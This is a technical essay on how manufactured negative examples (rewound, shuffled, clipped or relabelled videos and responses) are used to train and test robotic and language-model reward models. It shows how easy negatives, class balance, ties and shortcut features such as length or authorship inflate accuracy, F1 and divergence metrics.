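$$o_1,\dots,o_i,\;o_{i-1},\dots,o_{i-k}\quad\text{with targets}\quad \tfrac{1}{T},\dots,\tfrac{i}{T},\;\tfrac{i-1}{T},\dots,\tfrac{i-k}{T}.$$

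With $T=20$, $i=12$ and $k=5$, the target climbs to 0.60 and then falls to 0.35. In the paper's example, a robot grasps a cup, and the rewound frames look as if the robot then dropped the cup. A correct reward falls during the rewound frames, while a reward that tracks elapsed time keeps rising.

A grasp played in reverse only partly resembles a real drop. A dropped cup falls and may tip over and roll away, whereas the reversed grasp shows the gripper lowering the cup upright, letting go and retreating the way it came. Liang, Lin and colleagues (2026) make the same objection in *Robotic Reward Models in the Foundation-Model Era*, a survey of 114 methods, noting that a real setback unfolds forward in time. Other reversals are physically impossible, such as poured nuts leaping off a plate and back into a cup.

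Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that some rewinds are implausible, but argue that these do no harm in training because the reward model will never be given such sequences in use. That argument doesn't work for a test, because the model's score on an impossible video is little evidence of how it will score the failures that do occur.

Training on rewinds did help the reward model judge failures that weren't made by corrupting demonstrations. On 17 unseen simulated tasks, Zhang and colleagues collected two failures, two near-successes and two successes per task from policies at different stages of training. The rank correlation between the reward and the true order was 0.82 with rewinding and 0.56 without it. In another variant, the reward model was also given the position of every frame. Its scores followed time more closely on unseen demonstrations (0.85, against 0.79 for the original),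 but it ranked the policy videos worse (0.71, against 0.82). Anyone testing only on successes would therefore have chosen the version that was worse at ranking the policy videos.

Real robots are a harder case. Tian and colleagues compared ReWiND and two other reward models with human rankings from RoboArena, where people judge policies on physical robots. The models ordered 72% to 77% of pairs correctly for picking and placing, but only 52% to 62% for tool use (guessing gives 50%). Tian and colleagues argue that altered recordings of successes cannot represent closed-loop failures, in which a robot's mistake changes what it sees and therefore what it does next. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the other two models also performed poorly and did not rely on rewound negatives.

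### Shuffling frames

*Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) shuffles frames for a different purpose. Its method, GVL, gives 30 frames to a vision-language model, which takes both images and text, and asks what percentage of the task is complete in each. GVL shuffles the frames because the model tends to return steadily rising percentages when they are in order, whatever the robot does.

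GVL therefore shuffles the frames. It identifies the first frame as an anchor, because many videos look equally plausible in reverse. It then puts the predicted percentages back in chronological order and calculates their rank correlation with time. A correct reward gives a frame the same score wherever it appears in the input, so the correlation should be high for a clean success and lower for a run full of fumbles and repeated attempts. Shuffling removes the cue of frame order from the input, so it would be a mistake to label the shuffled video a failure.

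Without shuffling, the correlations were distributed similarly for successes and failures. With shuffling, a cut-off of 0.5 correctly classified 71% of episodes from a policy that succeeded about half the time on six simulated two-armed tasks. A low correlation can have causes other than failure. DROID, a large set of household demonstrations, averaged −0.01, and Ma and colleagues found that many of its low-scoring videos had poor camera angles or hidden objects. The method is unsuitable for wiping and stirring because their frames have no unique order.

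### FoMo Rewards, an early set of edits

Lubana, Brehmer and colleagues (2023) had already tried several of these operations together in *FoMo rewards*. An oracle policy with access to the simulator's internal state produced about 4,300 test trajectories for each of seven simulated tabletop tasks. The reward is the log-probability that a language model gives to the instruction after receiving the video, so values closer to zero are better. The table shows average scores for two tasks. "Contrastive" means that training lowered the scores of reversed videos and videos that repeat a single frame.

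| Task and training | Correct | Reversed | One frame repeated | One frame replaced | Other trajectory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Put in container, successes only | −4.56 | −5.72 | −7.16 | −15.21 | −37.85 |
| Put in container, contrastive | −6.55 | −32.30 | −19.33 | −19.21 | −34.81 |
| Rotate, successes only | −4.10 | −4.08 | −4.12 | −11.24 | −34.83 |
| Rotate, contrastive | −4.65 | −4.61 | −4.68 | −10.26 | −33.98 |

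A demonstration edited to repeat a single frame shows the robot doing nothing, so a correct reward should give it little credit. The reward model trained only on successes barely penalised this edit on either task. Contrastive training widened the gap in reward between original and corrupted demonstrations on the container task. However, the test used the same two edits as the training, so the result doesn't show how the model handles other failures.

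On the rotation task, reversed videos scored slightly higher than correct ones under both kinds of training. Some of the reversed videos may be mislabeled as negatives, because a half turn played backwards is still a half turn. A video with a single frame replaced by one from another trajectory is also a doubtful negative, because the robot still completes the task. Yet this edit lowered the success-only model's scores much more than a full reversal did.

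Lubana and colleagues also kept the video and changed the object, colour or texture named in the instruction. A correct reward should then fall, because the robot did not handle what the instruction names. On one task, the average score was exactly −1.84 both before and after the object edit, and the averages under the other two training methods did not change either. The edit probably left the instruction unchanged, which would make the "negatives" copies of the positives.

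### How RoboReward builds its negatives

Lee, Wagenmaker and colleagues (2026), in *RoboReward*, combine instruction changes with clipping on a large scale. Their reward model watches a whole episode and gives one score for its final state:

- **1:** no change relevant to the task
- **2:** a small but insufficient change towards the goal
- **3:** good progress, but a major requirement or several requirements are missing
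- **4:** everything is right except one minor requirement
- **5:** every requirement is met

Episodes from Open X-Embodiment start with a score of 5. The pipeline uses GPT-5 mini and Qwen3 4B, a small language model, to find tasks for which the same video would count as a failure. Lee and colleagues call this counterfactual relabelling.

1. Qwen3 corrects the spelling and grammar of the original instruction.
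2. GPT-5 mini receives one frame per second and describes the scene, the robot's actions and the final state.
3. GPT-5 mini plans alternative tasks for which the video would deserve 1, 2, 3 and 4.
4. Qwen3 writes one instruction for each score, starting with the lowest.
5. GPT-5 mini checks the instructions and scores against the video and the scale. If they are inconsistent, the pipeline generates a new set.

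Negative clipping keeps the original instruction and cuts the video at a few fixed fractions of its length. GPT-5 mini checks these scores too.

One of the paper's examples is a video of a robot placing a pepper in a pot on a stove. The shelf and cleaning instructions below come from the paper, and the other altered rows are invented examples that follow the paper's scale.

| Video | Instruction | Score | Reason |
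|---|---|---|---|
| Whole | Place the pepper in the pot | 5 | The task is complete |
| Whole | Place the pepper in the pot, stem up | 4 | The pepper lies on its side |
| Whole | Place the pepper in the shelf | 2 or 3 | Right object, wrong place |
| Whole | Clean the pot on the stove | 1 | The robot cleaned nothing |
| Ends before the grasp | Place the pepper in the pot | 1 | Nothing has moved |
| Ends just after the lift | Place the pepper in the pot | 2 | The pepper has barely moved |
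| Ends with the pepper above the pot | Place the pepper in the pot | 3 | The pepper is not in the pot |
| Ends as the empty gripper withdraws | Place the pepper in the pot | 5 | The task is complete, so this is not a negative |

A reward model that ignores the instruction would score the first four rows equally, and one that ignores the video would score all five rows with the original instruction equally. Using both operations makes it possible to detect either fault.

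Labels can be uncertain, as with the shelf instruction. Lee and colleagues call the outcome partial progress because the robot handled the pepper. They tell the checking model to reserve 3 for cases such as a wrong main spatial relation, which fits this example. But the pepper may be no closer to the shelf than before, which would justify a 2 or even a 1.

The robot moves competently in every row, without fumbling, spilling anything or hitting the stove. Clipping the video or changing the instruction cannot add a collision. Tian and colleagues show a robot that lifts a lid as instructed but knocks it into a bowl, which the instruction forbids. All three reward models they tested still gave it high scores.

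### Checking and size of the benchmark

The full dataset has 54,135 examples: 45,072 for training, 6,232 for validation and 2,831 for testing. No original task description appears in more than one set. The test set, RoboRewardBench, covers 14 types of robot and includes 1,000 RoboArena episodes, in which policies succeeded or failed naturally and people scored the results.

One annotator checked each test example. The annotator saw the video, the instruction, the proposed score, the scale and GPT-5 mini's reasons for accepting the score before accepting or rejecting the example. Lee and colleagues discarded the rejected examples and sampled the test set from the rest. This should remove many obvious errors, but seeing the reasons first may have made annotators more likely to agree with them. Because each example had only one annotator, agreement between annotators can't be measured.

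### Results for 22 models

The benchmark measures mean absolute error, the average distance between the predicted and correct scores:

$$\text{MAE}=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}|\hat r_i-r_i|.$$

An error of 1 means predictions are off by one point on average. Unlike pairwise accuracy, this measure uses the graded labels directly. The table gives the overall error and the error on RoboArena alone for all 22 models. The outside models date from 2025 or earlier, so the table doesn't include current frontier models.

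| Rank | Model | Overall error | RoboArena error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | RoboReward 8B | 0.665 | 0.768 |
| 2 | GPT-5 mini | 0.691 | 0.862 |
| 3 | GPT-5 | 0.811 | 1.028 |
| 4 | RoboReward 4B | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| 5 | Gemini 3 Pro (Preview) | 0.851 | 1.234 |
| 6 | GPT-5.2 | 0.887 | 0.973 |
| 7 | Qwen3-VL 8B | 0.892 | 0.847 |
| 8 | GPT-5.1 | 0.901 | 1.075 |
| 9 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.902 | 0.936 |
| 10 | Qwen3-VL 30B | 0.903 | 0.993 |
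| 11 | Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5 | 0.906 | 1.002 |
| 12 | Gemini 3 Flash (Preview) | 0.917 | 1.058 |
| 13 | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.943 | 1.190 |
| 14 | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 0.990 | 1.136 |
| 15 | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 0.991 | 0.848 |
| 16 | Qwen3-VL 4B | 1.032 | 0.929 |
| 17 | Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 1.137 | 1.064 |
| 18 | Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 1.172 | 1.035 |
| 19 | Llama 4 Maverick | 1.271 | 1.552 |
| 20 | GPT-5 nano | 1.295 | 1.290 |
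| 21 | Llama 4 Scout | 1.485 | 1.830 |
| 22 | Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 1.607 | 1.443 |

If the five scores were equally common, answering 3 every time would give an error of 1.2, lower than that of the bottom four models. The average error also doesn't show how serious individual mistakes are. Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, which Google trained for robotics, gave a score of 5 to a robot that left a drawer closed and a 2 to one that opened it.

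The ranking changes considerably on RoboArena. GPT-5 drops from third to eleventh and Gemini 3 Pro from fifth to eighteenth, while Qwen2.5-VL 72B rises from fifteenth to fourth. These shifts barely affect the overall score, which averages 23 subsets equally, so RoboArena contributes 35% of the examples but only about 4% of the score. The subsets differ in robots, cameras and tasks, so the changes in rank don't isolate the effect of natural failures.

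GPT-5 mini's second place may overstate its ability, because the same model helped write the negatives and selected which ones to keep. Examples where its output contradicted the label were less likely to reach the test. It ranks fifth on RoboArena, where people gave the original scores. The lower rank is consistent with an advantage from its role in the pipeline but doesn't prove one.

Lee and colleagues also trained the 4B model without some of the manufactured negatives.

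| Training data | Overall error | RoboArena error |
|---|---|---|
| All data | 0.845 | 0.806 |
| Without clips | 1.075 | 0.813 |
| Without clips or changed instructions | 1.450 | 0.797 |

The researchers conclude that manufactured negatives are needed for broad coverage, because RoboArena uses only one robot platform. However, the large gain was on a benchmark that contains the same kinds of manufactured negatives, and the negatives made almost no difference on natural failures. All three versions also trained on 7,337 natural episodes from RoboArena, which may have left little room for improvement on natural failures. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much manufactured negatives would help a developer who has no recorded failures. In separate simulations, policies trained with lower-error reward models tended to perform better.

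### Robometer's mix of manufactured and recorded failures

A recorded failure is hard to grade frame by frame, because the robot may make progress, lose it and recover. Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues avoid this problem by training their reward model, Robometer, partly on comparisons. When an expert demonstration and a failed attempt follow the same instruction, the model only has to learn that the expert did better. Their dataset of over a million trajectories includes many failures that have no progress score.

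Robometer learns from three kinds of pairs:

- **Different quality:** two attempts at the same task, such as a success and a recorded failure.
- **Different tasks:** two videos with only one of their instructions. The video that matches it should win, and the other gets a progress target of zero.
- **Rewound video:** a forward segment of a demonstration against a version that runs partly or wholly backwards.

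During training, every video in a pair has exactly eight frames, so the model cannot use length as a sign of quality.

The paper compares three versions on videos from new scenes to see what each part contributes. "Order in time" is the correlation between scores and time within successful videos. "Order of quality" is Kendall's rank correlation between final scores and the true order of failed, suboptimal and successful attempts.

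| Training | Order in time | Order of quality | Average gap between success and failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Progress scores only | 0.93 | 0.31 | 0.08 |
| + comparisons, no recorded failures | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.24 |
| + recorded failures | 0.94 | 0.64 | 0.32 |

Most of the improvement in ranking quality comes from comparisons made without recorded failures, and recorded failures add a further 0.10. The order in time hardly changes, so a test on successful videos would not have shown the improvement.

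Robometer also outperformed the RoboReward models when trained on RoboReward's data, with a quality correlation of 0.55 against 0.50 for RoboReward 4B and 0.47 for RoboReward 8B. Some of its advantage therefore comes from the training method. In experiments on a real robot arm, Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues found that RoboReward 4B often gave the top score when the robot picked up the wrong object. RoboReward's changed instructions were meant to teach the model to catch such errors, but the videos paired with them were successful Open X-Embodiment demonstrations of other tasks.

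## How easy negatives inflate accuracy, F1 and score divergence

Some valid negatives are easy, such as a worked solution pasted under an unrelated question or a video that stops before the robot has moved. Such negatives raise some metrics more than others.

### One reward model, two sets of negatives

Suppose a reward model's scores for demonstrations and for negatives are each normally distributed with standard deviation 1, with means $d$ and 0 respectively. Then $d$ is the gap between the two means in standard deviations. Crude edits give a larger $d$ than subtle ones.

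The score of a random demonstration minus the score of a random negative has mean $d$ and variance 2, so it is positive with probability $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi$ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This probability is the AUROC. *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model* derives the same formula for distinguishing people with a medical condition from people without it.

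For the metrics that need a threshold, we set it halfway between the means, at $d/2$. The reward model then accepts a share $\Phi(d/2)$ of the demonstrations and rejects the same share of the negatives. Balanced accuracy, the average of those two shares, is therefore $\Phi(d/2)$. If the two groups are the same size, precision, recall and F1 also equal $\Phi(d/2)$.

*Mathematical Foundations of Deep Learning* (2026) derives a closed form for the Kullback-Leibler divergence between two normal distributions, which reduces to $d^2/2$ when both variances are 1. The Wasserstein-1 distance is $d$, because one distribution is the other shifted by $d$. The Jensen-Shannon divergence has no closed form, so its values below come from numerical integration.

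| Metric | Formula | Hard negatives, $d=0.5$ | Easy negatives, $d=3$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC | $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$ | 0.638 | 0.983 |
| Balanced accuracy | $\Phi(d/2)$ | 0.599 | 0.933 |
| F1, equal classes | $\Phi(d/2)$ | 0.599 | 0.933 |
| Kullback-Leibler | $d^2/2$ | 0.125 | 4.5 |
| Jensen-Shannon | none | 0.030 | 0.527 |
| Wasserstein-1 | $d$ | 0.5 | 3 |

Both columns could describe the same reward model on the same demonstrations, with only the negatives changed. The gap grows sixfold, so the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which scales with the square of the gap, grows 36-fold.

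Easy negatives also make improvement harder to detect. If a better reward model widens the gap from 0.5 to 1 standard deviation, AUROC rises by 12 points, from 0.638 to 0.760. Widening the gap from 3 to 3.5 standard deviations raises AUROC by one point, from 0.983 to 0.993. Real scores are rarely normal, but any metric with a ceiling of 1 will compress differences near the top.

### Mixing easy and hard negatives

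Most test sets contain both kinds. If a share $e$ of the pairs is easy, and a reward model gets $a_E$ of the easy pairs and $a_H$ of the hard ones right, its overall accuracy is

$$a=e\,a_E+(1-e)\,a_H.$$

Take a set with 80% easy pairs, and two reward models that both get 99% of them right. On the hard pairs, one is right 60% of the time and the other 75%. Their overall accuracies are

$$0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.60=0.912,\qquad 0.8\times0.99+0.2\times0.75=0.942.$$

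The 15-point difference shrinks to 3 points, and the weaker model scores over 91% even though it is only slightly better than guessing on the hard pairs. AUROC is likewise a weighted average of its values on the easy and hard negatives. With 80% of the negatives at $d=3$ and the rest at $d=0.5$, it is 0.914.

A smaller difference takes more data to detect. For a two-sided test at 5% significance with 80% power, in which each reward model sees its own independent sample, the number of pairs per model is approximately

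$$n=\frac{(1.960+0.842)^2\,\big[a_1(1-a_1)+a_2(1-a_2)\big]}{(a_1-a_2)^2}.$$

The squared term is about 7.85. For hard pairs alone and for the mixture, this gives

$$n_{\text{hard}}=\frac{7.85\,(0.2400+0.1875)}{0.15^2}\approx149,\qquad n_{\text{mixed}}=\frac{7.85\,(0.0803+0.0546)}{0.03^2}\approx1{,}177.$$

So about 1,200 mixed pairs are as informative as about 150 hard ones. About 235 of the mixed pairs would be hard, and the tester needs more than 150 because the easy pairs add noise, through occasional errors and through chance variation in how many hard pairs the sample contains.

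Running both reward models on the same pairs helps, and *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends analysing the difference between two models question by question. In the most favourable case, the stronger model gets every pair right that the weaker one does. The tester then needs about 50 hard pairs or 260 mixed ones, according to the standard sample-size formula for McNemar's test, which uses only the pairs where the two models disagree. Only 52 of the 260 mixed pairs are hard, so even in this case the other 208 contribute nothing to the comparison.

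Published comparisons run into this limit. *evalci* (2026), which introduces a software library for such statistics, re-analysed a public comparison of language models and found that a third of the gaps between adjacent models in the ranking were not statistically significant. The problem also grows over time. *The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) argues that improving models master a benchmark's easy items first, so the share of items that still separate them shrinks.

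### When easy negatives reverse a ranking

So far, both reward models have been equally good on easy pairs. If the model that is worse on hard pairs is better on easy pairs, it will rank first overall when the share of easy pairs is large enough.

*From Open Text Models to Open Multimodal Reasoners* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) reports on Apertus 1.5, an openly documented family of language models. To choose a judge for training, the developers tested several language models on RM-Bench by having them score responses for helpfulness. On the benchmark's hard split, a judge that prefers polished style over substance picks the wrong response.

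| Judge | Easy split | Hard split | 50% easy | 90% easy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | 88.5 | 67.9 | 78.2 | 86.4 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 85.4 | 80.9 | 83.2 | 85.0 |

The last two columns are calculated from the first two. The smaller judge leads by 13 points on hard pairs and trails by 3.1 on easy ones, so the two judges tie when $3.1e=13(1-e)$, where $e$ is the share of easy pairs. That share is about 81%, and above it the larger judge scores higher. A tester who used only easy pairs like these would have picked the larger judge, which style misleads more often.

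The wording of the question has a similar effect. When Qwen3-235B scored truthfulness instead of helpfulness, its accuracy fell from 88.5% to 82.2% on the easy split but rose from 67.9% to 80.4% on the hard one. Scoring helpfulness therefore gives higher overall accuracy only when more than about 66% of the pairs are easy. RM-Bench prevents both reversals by weighting its easy, normal and hard splits equally. They can still occur in a set of corrupted negatives if nobody controls the mix of easy and hard pairs that the editing program produces.

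### F1 and the balance of classes

A reward model that calls every example positive gets an F1 of 0.667 on a balanced test set, and more when positives are in the majority. If $p$ is the share of positives, its recall is 1 and its precision is $p$, so

$$F1=\frac{2p}{1+p},$$

as *RUBRIC* (2026) also shows. This baseline rises to 0.889 at $p=0.8$ and 0.947 at $p=0.9$.

Corruption makes the class balance arbitrary, since a program can produce one negative per demonstration or ten. The next table uses the same two normal-score cases, with the threshold at the midpoint, and changes only the number of examples in each class.

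| Test set | F1, $d=0.5$ | F1, $d=3$ | F1, everything positive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 negatives per demonstration | 0.213 | 0.717 | 0.167 |
| 1 negative per demonstration | 0.599 | 0.933 | 0.667 |
| 10 demonstrations per negative | 0.731 | 0.962 | 0.952 |

AUROC stays at 0.638 for the poorly separated case and 0.983 for the well separated case as the class balance changes. Yet the poorly separated case has a higher F1 with ten demonstrations per negative (0.731) than the well separated case has with ten negatives per demonstration (0.717). F1 values from test sets with different class balances are therefore not comparable.

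Choosing the threshold to maximise F1 makes the problem worse. For $d=0.5$ with equal classes, a threshold at the midpoint gives an F1 of 0.599, below the baseline. Moving the threshold down to one standard deviation below the average negative raises F1 to 0.673, but the reward model then accepts 84% of the negatives. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that, in the limiting case of a classifier with no information, the threshold with the highest expected F1 labels every example positive.

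F1 also depends on which class the tester treats as positive. In the last row of the table, the reward model with $d=3$ has an F1 of 0.962 when demonstrations are the positive class. The same decisions give 0.717 when the negative examples are treated as the positive class.

Ma, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *From Faithfulness to Correctness*, dealt with this problem in real data. They train reward models to find factual errors in answers to questions from a Tencent search engine. Annotators labelled 93,322 sentences, and 86.86% were correct. In the test portion the share was 87.86%, so a model that marks every sentence correct would get an F1 of

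$$\frac{2\times0.8786}{1+0.8786}\approx0.935.$$

The paper compares a model trained on whole answers, one trained on single sentences, and versions of its own "thinking-supervised" model. That model first judges whether a sentence agrees with the supporting documents and then whether it is true.

| Model | F1, correct sentences | F1, incorrect sentences |
|---|---|---|
| Trained on whole answers | 0.833 | 0.256 |
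| Trained on single sentences | 0.927 | 0.319 |
| Thinking-supervised, no written reasoning | 0.929 | 0.324 |
| Thinking-supervised | 0.924 | 0.338 |
| Thinking-supervised, plus reinforcement learning | 0.924 | 0.345 |
| Every sentence marked correct | 0.935 | 0 |
| Every sentence marked incorrect | 0 | 0.217 |

The last two rows are calculated, with F1 set to 0 where a model finds no examples of the class. No trained model beats marking everything correct on the F1 for correct sentences, although every trained model finds some errors and marking everything correct finds none. Which trained model is best also depends on the column. Ma, Shi and colleagues chose the F1 for incorrect sentences as a main measure for this reason. By that measure, even their best model is far from reliable, scoring 0.345 against 0.217 for marking everything incorrect.

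### How each divergence misleads

Easy negatives also distort the divergence between score distributions, although it seems not to depend on a threshold or class balance. Kullback-Leibler divergence averages $\ln(p/q)$ over the demonstration scores, where $p$ and $q$ are the score distributions of demonstrations and negatives. The largest terms come from scores that demonstrations often get and negatives almost never do, where the reward model has the least difficulty. The divergence is infinite if one of 1,000 demonstrations falls in a bin with no negatives, even if the other 999 are spread over the bins almost exactly as the negatives are.

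Testers can add a small constant to empty bins, but then the constant determines the result. If all demonstrations fall in one bin and all negatives in others, a constant of $10^{-6}$ gives a divergence of about 13.8, and $10^{-12}$ gives 27.6.

The divergence also depends on the spread of the scores. *Gaussian Word Embedding with a Wasserstein Distance Loss* (2018) gives an example with means $\varepsilon$ apart and variance $\varepsilon^3$, for which the Kullback-Leibler divergence is $1/(2\varepsilon)$. With $\varepsilon=0.01$, the means differ by only 0.01 but the divergence is 50. Such a large value is reasonable if the concern is ranking, since the standard deviation is 0.001 and the two groups hardly ever overlap, but it would mislead anyone who read it as a large difference in reward.

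Jensen-Shannon divergence stays finite, but it levels off once the distributions barely overlap. When $d$ doubles from 3 to 6, it rises from 0.527 to 0.689, just short of its maximum of 0.693. *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) shows the same saturation with shifted normal distributions, while Wasserstein-1 keeps growing with the shift.

For reward models, that continued growth is a mixed blessing. Take again 80% easy negatives with a gap of 3 and 20% hard ones with a gap of 0.5. Every part of the negative distribution lies below the demonstrations, so Wasserstein-1 equals the difference in means:

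$$W_1=0.8\times3+0.2\times0.5=2.5.$$

Doubling the gap on the hard negatives raises the Wasserstein-1 distance to 2.6. Widening the gap on the easy negatives from 3 to 3.2 instead raises it to 2.66. A reward model can therefore gain more by scoring easy negatives slightly lower than by getting much better at hard ones. Because Wasserstein-1 is in the units of the reward, comparing two reward models also requires a common scale. Dividing by the standard deviation helps, but this should be done separately for easy and hard negatives, because a mixture of the two has a wider spread than either.

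The preference pairs that Xu, Turki and colleagues made to train Apertus show how large such gaps can become. For each prompt, a judge scored responses from 24 language models, with 0.5 billion to 675 billion parameters, on a scale from 1 to 5. The developers paired the highest-scoring response with the lowest. The average gap was 3.766 out of a possible 4, and 97.9% of the pairs were at least two points apart. Testing the judge on these pairs would give a near-perfect result by construction, because the developers used its own scores to select them.

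None of these divergences shows which group scores higher, so a tester who reports one also needs to report the signed difference in means or the AUROC.

### Clustered scores and ties

Some reward models produce only a few distinct scores. A judge that scores from 1 to 5 in whole numbers can give a demonstration a 5 and gibberish a 1, but it may give a 4 to both a sound solution and one with a subtle mistake. Ties are therefore more common on hard pairs, where the rule for counting them can affect the result more than the judge's quality does.

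Suppose a judge ties on 60% of hard pairs, is right on 30%, and is wrong on 10%. On easy pairs, it never ties and is right 99% of the time.

| Treatment of ties | Hard pairs | Mixture with 80% easy pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Errors | 30% | 85.2% |
| Half credit | 60% | 91.2% |
| Left out | 75% | 96.8% |

Leaving ties out gives the highest accuracy of any way of handling them, because it removes mainly hard pairs. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (2026) had language models compare search results twice, with the order swapped, and counted a reversed preference as a tie. Tie rates ranged from about 24% to over 45% and rose as the comparisons got harder. Without the ties, every model was over 85% accurate.

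Lian, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *SoliReward*, report an extreme case among reward models for generated video. Human raters marked each video as a pass or a fail, and the test measured how often a reward model gave the passing video in a pair the higher score. On whether a video matched its text prompt, LiFT scored 1.75% and UnifiedReward 16.45%, while guessing would give about 50%. The researchers attribute the low figures to score clustering, in which the models give many videos identical ratings, and a tie earns no credit. If all of LiFT's remaining pairs were ties, half credit for each would raise its score to about 51%, and the 1.75% would reflect a failure to distinguish between videos rather than a reversed ranking.

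Score clustering can go unnoticed on familiar data. Lian and colleagues trained a reward model with a common design that computes the score from the last token using a single linear layer. Its scores clustered, but it still reached 72.41% accuracy on videos like those in its training data. On videos from other generators, its accuracy fell to 31.92%. The accuracy of their own design, which combines information from several layers of the network, fell from 79.02% to 60.25%.

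Lian and colleagues also found two reward models with nearly the same accuracy, 78.32% and 78.48%, but average score margins of 2.97 and 3.72. The one with the smaller margin gave worse results when it guided the training of a video generator, and they conclude that a large margin is a prerequisite for a good reward model. However, when they enlarged their reward model from 8 to 14 billion parameters, accuracy on prompt matching for unfamiliar videos rose from 63.46% to 65.29%, while the margin shrank from 0.92 to 0.71. Like Wasserstein-1, the margin depends on the scale of the reward and can grow because of easy pairs alone.

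A judge that often gives two responses the same score may still be able to tell them apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026), GPT-5 used only about 20 distinct values on a 100-point scale and tied on 67% of the pairs within a prompt. When asked directly which response was better on 3,662 tied pairs with a known better response, it chose one 97.9% of the time and was right in 78.5% of cases. In *IRPM* (2026), averaging eight scores per response cut the tie rate from 8.2% to 0.47%.

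### Reporting results by difficulty

The simplest remedy is to report results for easy and hard pairs separately. The tester should sort the pairs without using the reward models under test, since sorting them by a model's own errors guarantees that the model does badly on the "hard" ones. *Agent-RewardBench* (2025) used three small models to sort pairs into easy, medium and hard, and found that the order of difficulty held for other models.

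Each group also needs an interval. For an observed accuracy $\hat a$ on $n$ pairs, the 95% Wilson interval, with $z=1.96$, is

$$\frac{\hat a+\dfrac{z^2}{2n}\pm z\sqrt{\dfrac{\hat a(1-\hat a)}{n}+\dfrac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1+\dfrac{z^2}{n}}.$$

*Building Legal Reward Models for Grounding and Abstention* (2026) uses the Wilson interval instead of the simpler Wald interval, $\hat a\pm z\sqrt{\hat a(1-\hat a)/n}$, because the Wilson interval remains accurate for small groups and for results near 0 or 1. One of the paper's groups has only 47 pairs. If a reward model got all 47 right, the Wald interval would run from 100% to 100%, and the Wilson interval from 92.4% to 100%.

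Here are the two reward models from the mixture example, on 800 easy and 200 hard pairs:

| Pairs | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Easy, 800 | 99.0% (98.0 to 99.5) | 99.0% (98.0 to 99.5) |
| Hard, 200 | 60.0% (53.1 to 66.5) | 75.0% (68.6 to 80.5) |
| All, 1,000 | 91.2% (89.3 to 92.8) | 94.2% (92.6 to 95.5) |

The overall intervals overlap slightly, but the intervals for the hard pairs do not, even though they use a fifth of the data. Overlap is only a rough guide when both models were tested on the same pairs. For that case, *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) recommends using Bonett and Price's method to compute an interval for the paired difference.

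These intervals assume that pairs are independent, but pairs with corrupted negatives often aren't. A reward model that misranks one edit of a demonstration is likely to misrank others. With $m$ negatives per demonstration and a correlation $\rho$ between their outcomes, the effective number of pairs is the actual number divided by $1+(m-1)\rho$. At ten negatives per demonstration and a correlation of 0.3, the divisor is 3.7, so 1,000 pairs give about as much information as 270 independent ones. Collecting more demonstrations therefore narrows the interval faster than making more edits of the same ones.

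## How a model can spot a negative without judging quality

A reward model can rank hard and easy pairs correctly for reasons unrelated to quality. If careful people wrote every demonstration and a small language model wrote every negative, the reward model can score perfectly by recognising who wrote each response. A cue like this, which separates demonstrations from negatives without reflecting quality, is a shortcut. The main shortcuts are author style, length, fluency, topic mismatch between prompt and response, and traces of the corruption. Collecting more pairs does not help, because it only narrows the confidence interval around an accuracy that measures the wrong ability.

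### How a difference between the groups becomes a score

Shortcuts do the most damage when the reward model trained on negatives made in the same way as the test's. Li, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling*, work out what the standard preference loss teaches in that case. Let $p(y\mid x)$ be the probability of response $y$ among the positives for prompt $x$, and $q(y\mid x)$ its probability among the negatives. If the loss compares each positive with negatives drawn independently of it, and the scorer can be any function, the best possible score is

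$$s^\star(x,y)=\frac{1}{\beta}\,\log\frac{p(y\mid x)}{q(y\mid x)}+C,$$

where $\beta$ is a scaling factor in the loss and $C$ a constant. Any feature that is more common among the positives raises the score, whether or not it has to do with quality.

Suppose 80% of positives and 40% of negatives are correct, while 90% of positives and 10% of negatives are short, with correctness and length independent within each group. With $\beta=1$ and the constant omitted, a short wrong response scores $\ln 9+\ln\tfrac13\approx1.10$, and a long correct one scores $\ln\tfrac19+\ln 2\approx-1.50$. The optimal scorer ranks the wrong response higher because length separates the two groups better than correctness does.

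### Who wrote the text

*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal, 2026) presents PARED, a method that learns a reward by training a classifier to tell expert demonstrations from a policy's own outputs. PARED reduces each response to eight numbers: helpfulness and harmlessness scores from a separate language model, the shares of five topics, and the length. A logistic regression on these numbers, their squares and their products estimates the probability that the response is a demonstration, and the reward is the logarithm of that probability.

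GPT-5.1 generated the demonstrations and was instructed to write for either adults or children. GPT-OSS-20B, a smaller open model, generated the negatives. The table shows the AUROC on prompts not used for fitting.

| Demonstrations | Negatives | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, for adults | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.833 |
| GPT-5.1, for children | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.910 |
| GPT-5.1, both audiences, one classifier | GPT-OSS-20B | 0.873 |
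| GPT-5.1 with the demonstration prompts | GPT-5.1 with a neutral prompt | 0.676 |

In the last row, a control, the same model wrote both sides. If the scores were normally distributed with equal spread, the fall from 0.873 to 0.676 would mean that the gap between the two groups shrank from 1.6 standard deviations to 0.65. Part of the original separation probably came from differences between the models that wrote the responses. None of the eight features measures style directly, but length and topic shares can differ between two models answering the same prompts.

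With this control, however, the classifier has to tell audience-specific answers from neutral ones by the same strong model, and those neutral answers may well be better than GPT-OSS-20B's. The drop therefore reflects both the loss of author cues and a smaller difference in quality, and these figures can't separate the two.

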